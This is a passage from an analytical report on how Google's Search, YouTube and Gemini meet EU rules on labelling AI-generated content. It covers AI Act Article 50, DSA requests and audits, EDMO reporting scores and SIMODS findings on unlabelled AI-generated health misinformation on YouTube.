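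Google's caveat that it can't always announce launches in advance could explain why it didn't mention a tool before October, but not why it answered "no" in March 2026 when asked what it had introduced in the previous half-year. The most likely explanation is that someone carelessly copied the old answer and nobody checked it against YouTube's announcements. It is hard to see a motive for hiding the launch, since the copied answer made Google look less active than it was.

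The caveat about future plans does apply to YouTube's automatic detection of undisclosed AI content, which began in 2026, after the period covered by the latest available report.

### The AI Act's binding rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed legal duties covering much of what Commitment 15 addresses only loosely. Some duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others on deployers, which use the systems professionally.

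The adopted law keeps two duties from the 2021 draft. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The law also requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect its origin. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, gives providers of generators already on the market a few extra months to comply with the marking duty.

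Deployers must now also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Both provider duties apply to Gemini, which Google never listed under Commitment 15. If someone asks Gemini for a realistic picture of a flooded polling station, the law requires a machine-readable mark in that picture, whether or not Google has signed any commitment. SynthID meets much of this duty. The interoperability requirement may be harder to meet because other companies' software generally can't read Google's image watermark, which is a good reason to attach C2PA metadata as well. The marking duty also appears to cover the text of AI Overviews and YouTube's video tools for creators.

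Article 50 does much less about the videos other people upload to YouTube. A party that uses AI to fake a speech by its opponent is a deployer and must disclose that it did so. As in the draft, this duty does not cover YouTube, which only hosts the video, or private people who make deepfakes for fun. The relevant binding rule for these videos is Article 35 of the DSA, which lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may need to take against systemic risks. YouTube's labels therefore still depend on its own policy, on Commitment 15 and on how strictly the Commission applies Article 35.

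The Commission has also published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties in Article 50. Google said in July 2026 that it was signing. This code is voluntary too, but Article 50 would have bound Google even if it had refused to sign, whereas a company that drops a commitment from the disinformation Code is no longer bound by it. Article 50 does not require companies to publish regular figures on how much content they mark or how often detection fails. The public still depends on the half-yearly reports for such figures, and Commitment 15 does not require companies to include them.

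## How the Commission, auditors and researchers judged the measures

The European Commission has mostly commented on Google's AI measures in statements about all the large platforms together. On 26 September 2023, in the reporting round covering January to June, Jourová commended the platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards" that tell users when content is synthetic. According to *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023), a news item by the law firm Akin, she also urged them to "intensify" their efforts because realistic AI products had great potential to create and spread disinformation, especially around elections.

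This praise was generous to Google, which had reported plans for AI images in Search but no new measures on AI content for that half-year.

In its written comment on the same reports, the Commission noted that platforms had described their recent safeguards for generative AI, but it did not assess those safeguards. It made a general request for "more targeted, complete and meaningful data". The Google figures it cited concerned advertising and 411 YouTube channels closed over a Russian influence operation. None concerned AI, and there was no figure to cite from Commitment 15 because it has no numerical indicator.

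The Commission demanded less in its later comments. The European Commission's *Online platforms report on measures to protect European election integrity* (2024) mentions generative AI in one sentence, noting that signatories had indicated what safeguards they took. In March 2026 the Commission described the reports for July to December 2025 without asking any company for better data. None of the three comments contains a finding on whether Google complied with Commitment 15.

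According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board assessed the Code against the DSA's conditions when they endorsed it in February 2025. A code can meet those conditions even if some of its signatories do little, so the endorsement was not a verdict on Google either.

### Questions under the Digital Services Act

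On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Search, YouTube and six other services. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*, the Commission asked for details of how they assessed the risks of generative AI and the spread of false information. ClickOnDetroit's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms how they're reducing generative* (2024) gives the viral spread of deepfakes as an example of those risks.

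The services had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*. The Commission then had about six weeks to act on the last replies before the European elections in June.

The Commission did act on Microsoft's first reply about Bing. Its press release of 17 May 2024, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, announced a legally binding request for internal documents and data missing from that reply. The Commission suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA through false answers from its chatbot, the spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft had ten days to respond and could be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover if it did not.

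That decision concerned only Bing and does not show that Google's answers satisfied the Commission. The Commission had asked about a chatbot and an image generator that Microsoft had built into Bing, a search engine subject to the DSA's strictest duties. Google may have faced less pressure partly because its chatbot, Gemini, was a separate product from Search. AI Overviews and AI Mode have since made that separation much less clear.

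### How complete Google's reports are

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy experts, examined the platforms' reports for January to June 2024. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) gives each company a score of low, partial or high for each of eight commitments. Two reviewers per service assessed the reports using a fixed grid and checked the companies' statements against outside sources where they could.

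Commitment 15 is not one of the eight commitments studied, so the study does not assess Google's AI measures. It shows how thoroughly Google reports on other subjects, including some for which the Code requires figures. Search and YouTube share a single score, so good reporting on one can hide poor reporting on the other.

| Commitment | Google's score |
|---|---|
| 17: media literacy | Partial |
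| 21: tools for identifying disinformation | Partial |
| 26: access to anonymised data | Partial |
| 27: governance of sensitive data | Low |
| 28: cooperation with researchers | Partial |
| 30: cooperation with fact-checkers | High |
| 31: use of fact-checks in services | High |
| 32: information for fact-checkers | Low |

Google's only two high scores were for its commitments to work with fact-checkers. By the time the study appeared in June 2025, Google had dropped both of those commitments, along with Commitments 21, 27 and 32, which meant it had abandoned most of the commitments the study scored.

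Botan and Meyer found that Google's media literacy tools were well structured, but that Google had published no data on how many people used them or whether they helped. The criticism about usage seems too harsh, because Google published view counts for its About This Result panel, at least for the half-years before and after the one they studied. The criticism about effectiveness is fair, since view counts don't show whether anyone judged a web page better as a result.

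Google's figures on AI labels have the same weakness, since they count how often YouTube displayed a label. Other companies have reported what users do after seeing a label. For the first half of 2023, TikTok reported that about 30% of users cancelled a share when they saw its label for unverified content, and Meta reported 37% for fact-checked posts on Facebook. Some of those users might have cancelled anyway, so the figures don't isolate the labels' effect, but they are still more useful than a count of displays. YouTube could presumably publish a similar figure for its AI label, such as how many viewers stop watching when it appears.

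Google defends its deepfake removal figures by saying they are only a best estimate. That reasonably excuses imprecise figures, but it doesn't explain why some are missing.

EDMO also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. Overall, they rated Google's efforts "good" for users, researchers and fact-checkers, and better than Microsoft's or TikTok's in every area. Botan and Meyer present these ratings as perceptions. The evidence is thin, especially for YouTube, where the ratings come from very few people. Only 21 experts gave valid answers on measures for users, and between them they listed nine tools, activities or partnerships from Search and one from YouTube.

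### AI-generated misinformation on YouTube

The most direct outside evidence on YouTube's labels comes from SIMODS, a project that measures how common misleading content is on large platforms. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads the project with other fact-checkers and a Catalan university. The project's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Unlike the first measurement, it counts AI-generated content separately.

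The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts by searching for roughly 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Covid-19", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts, then drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views. A video with a million views was therefore 100 times as likely to be sampled as one with 10,000.

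Fact-checkers then sorted the posts into categories. For each misleading post, they noted whether it contained AI-generated images or video and whether the platform or creator had clearly labelled it.

| Platform | Misleading posts | AI-generated share of misleading posts | Labelled AI-generated posts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 15 |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 2 |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 1 |
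| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | None found | 0 |

YouTube's figure of 12.3% (margin of error 10.6% to 13.9%) is up from about 8.5% in spring 2025. The sample contains only posts that matched the keywords, and the percentage leaves out entertainment and anything else unrelated to public affairs, so it does not measure how much of everything people watch on YouTube is misleading. The percentage also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones that support a false narrative without stating a falsehood. On the same basis, AI-generated misleading videos made up roughly 2% of the YouTube sample.

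The last column of the table needs explanation. Science Feedback reports that 16.5% of all the AI-generated misleading posts had a visible label, and gives 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. It presents these three figures as the labelling rate on each platform, but they cannot be, because the overall rate could not then be higher than 14%. They add up to almost exactly 16.5%, so they are probably shares of all the AI-generated posts in the sample. The percentages are consistent with 109 such posts, 18 of them labelled, including one YouTube video.

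YouTube's own rate was therefore probably higher than 0.9%. The report's other figures imply two or three dozen AI-generated misleading videos from YouTube, which would put the rate at around 3% or 4%. That is too few videos to give a precise rate, but almost none of them had a label.

The true labelling rate may be even lower, because the fact-checkers had to spot unlabelled AI content by eye and probably missed some convincing fakes. But not every missing label broke YouTube's rule, which covers only realistic content. The fact-checkers counted any video with AI-generated images or footage, so they would have counted a misleading talk illustrated with a few obviously synthetic cartoons as unlabelled, even though it would not break the rule.

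One of the report's examples is much harder to excuse. On one YouTube channel, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her, gives health advice. In a video with 61,700 views, she says that honey can raise testosterone in humans, but there is no solid evidence for this. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and earned money through YouTube, and nothing told viewers that the doctor did not exist.

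A viewer could easily mistake her for a real person, so the creator should have disclosed the use of AI. Because the subject was health, YouTube's rule also called for a prominent label on the video player. YouTube could have added the label itself but had not. Science Feedback overlooks this type of label when it describes YouTube's labels as appearing only in the description.

Health accounted for 61% of the AI-generated misinformation that the fact-checkers found on YouTube. People selling fake cures have a reason to use AI-generated doctors all year, not only during elections. The fact-checkers' findings don't contradict Google's reassuring conclusion about synthetic content in 2024, which concerned politics. But they suggest that Google focused on the wrong subject when it wrote most about AI in its election chapters.

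The findings are compatible with the billions of label displays that YouTube reported for the second half of 2025, because most of those displays may come from creators who disclose their use of AI. People who use AI to create fake doctors don't disclose it.

In its report for the same half-year, Google wrote that supporting a healthy information ecosystem is work that is "never finished" and that it remains committed to it. That statement does not address unlabelled videos, which YouTube's automatic detection has targeted since 2026. The October 2025 figures predate this change, so a third round of measurements with the same method could show whether it made a difference.

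Advertising income may be part of the problem. The researchers found that 83 of 103 eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly shared misinformation (81%) appeared to earn advertising money, compared with 90% of eligible credible channels. On Facebook the gap was much wider, at 22% against 51%. Suspension from the Partner Programme, one of YouTube's current penalties for non-disclosure, would hurt a channel like Dr Navarro's if YouTube noticed the non-disclosure.

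### Why prevalence cannot show whether labels work

A labelled video stays online and still counts as misleading if it is false, so the rise from 8.5% to 12.3% does not show that YouTube's labels failed. The figure would have been 12.3% even if YouTube had labelled every AI-generated video in the sample. It also depends on what was in the news that month and on the choice of keywords.

A researcher could learn more by uploading a set of AI-generated videos without disclosing that AI made them, then counting how many YouTube labels. In a second test, to measure whether a label changes what people believe, the researcher could show one group a fake video with the label and another group the same video without it, then ask both what they think happened. SIMODS's figures on labels are closer to the first test, although its researchers couldn't know for certain which videos were AI-generated.

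YouTube would be better placed to do this kind of work, or to let others do it. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, citing Article 40.12 of the DSA, which covers publicly available data. Only LinkedIn provided one. YouTube gave the researchers access to its data interface, so they could run their own searches but had to do more work to get comparable results.

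This experience weakens Google's case for relying on Article 40 instead of Commitment 27. Commitment 27 concerns more sensitive data and a different part of the article, but if researchers can't get a random sample of public videos, they have reason to doubt that getting other data through Article 40 will be easy.

The European Media and Information Fund paid for SIMODS, and Botan and Meyer credit Google with supporting that fund, so Google can't easily dismiss the project as the work of opponents.

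### The missing audit opinion

An independent auditor with access to Google's internal records could settle some of these questions, but the first two DSA audits came too early to cover the Code. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers the period up to 31 May 2024, and the audit that Google (2025) responded to ends a year later.

The 2026 audits should be the first to cover Commitment 15. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reported that some were still unpublished on 1 December. A search in early December found no audit of Search or YouTube for the period after 1 July 2025, and so no audit opinion on Commitment 15.

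Past audits suggest that such an opinion might not reveal much. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round and found that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They generally did not check whether the countermeasure worked. Most opinions on the systemic risk duties were positive or "positive with comments", and only X received any negative ones.

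An auditor who took the same approach to Measure 15.1 would check only whether Google has policies against manipulative AI content, and Google would probably pass. To find out how many AI-generated videos YouTube fails to label, the auditor would have to go beyond the wording of the measure and test a sample, which the Code allows but does not require.

The companies' own risk assessments under the DSA are another possible source. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found that the assessments published in November 2025 had not changed substantively on elections and civic debate. Scott and Jahangir found references to generative AI throughout the 2026 assessments. Google added risks to people who turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and risks from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

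TikTok reported more detail about its labels than YouTube did. It said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear how much of the synthetic content on TikTok this covers. YouTube's count of displays does not show how many videos were labelled or how many labels YouTube added itself.
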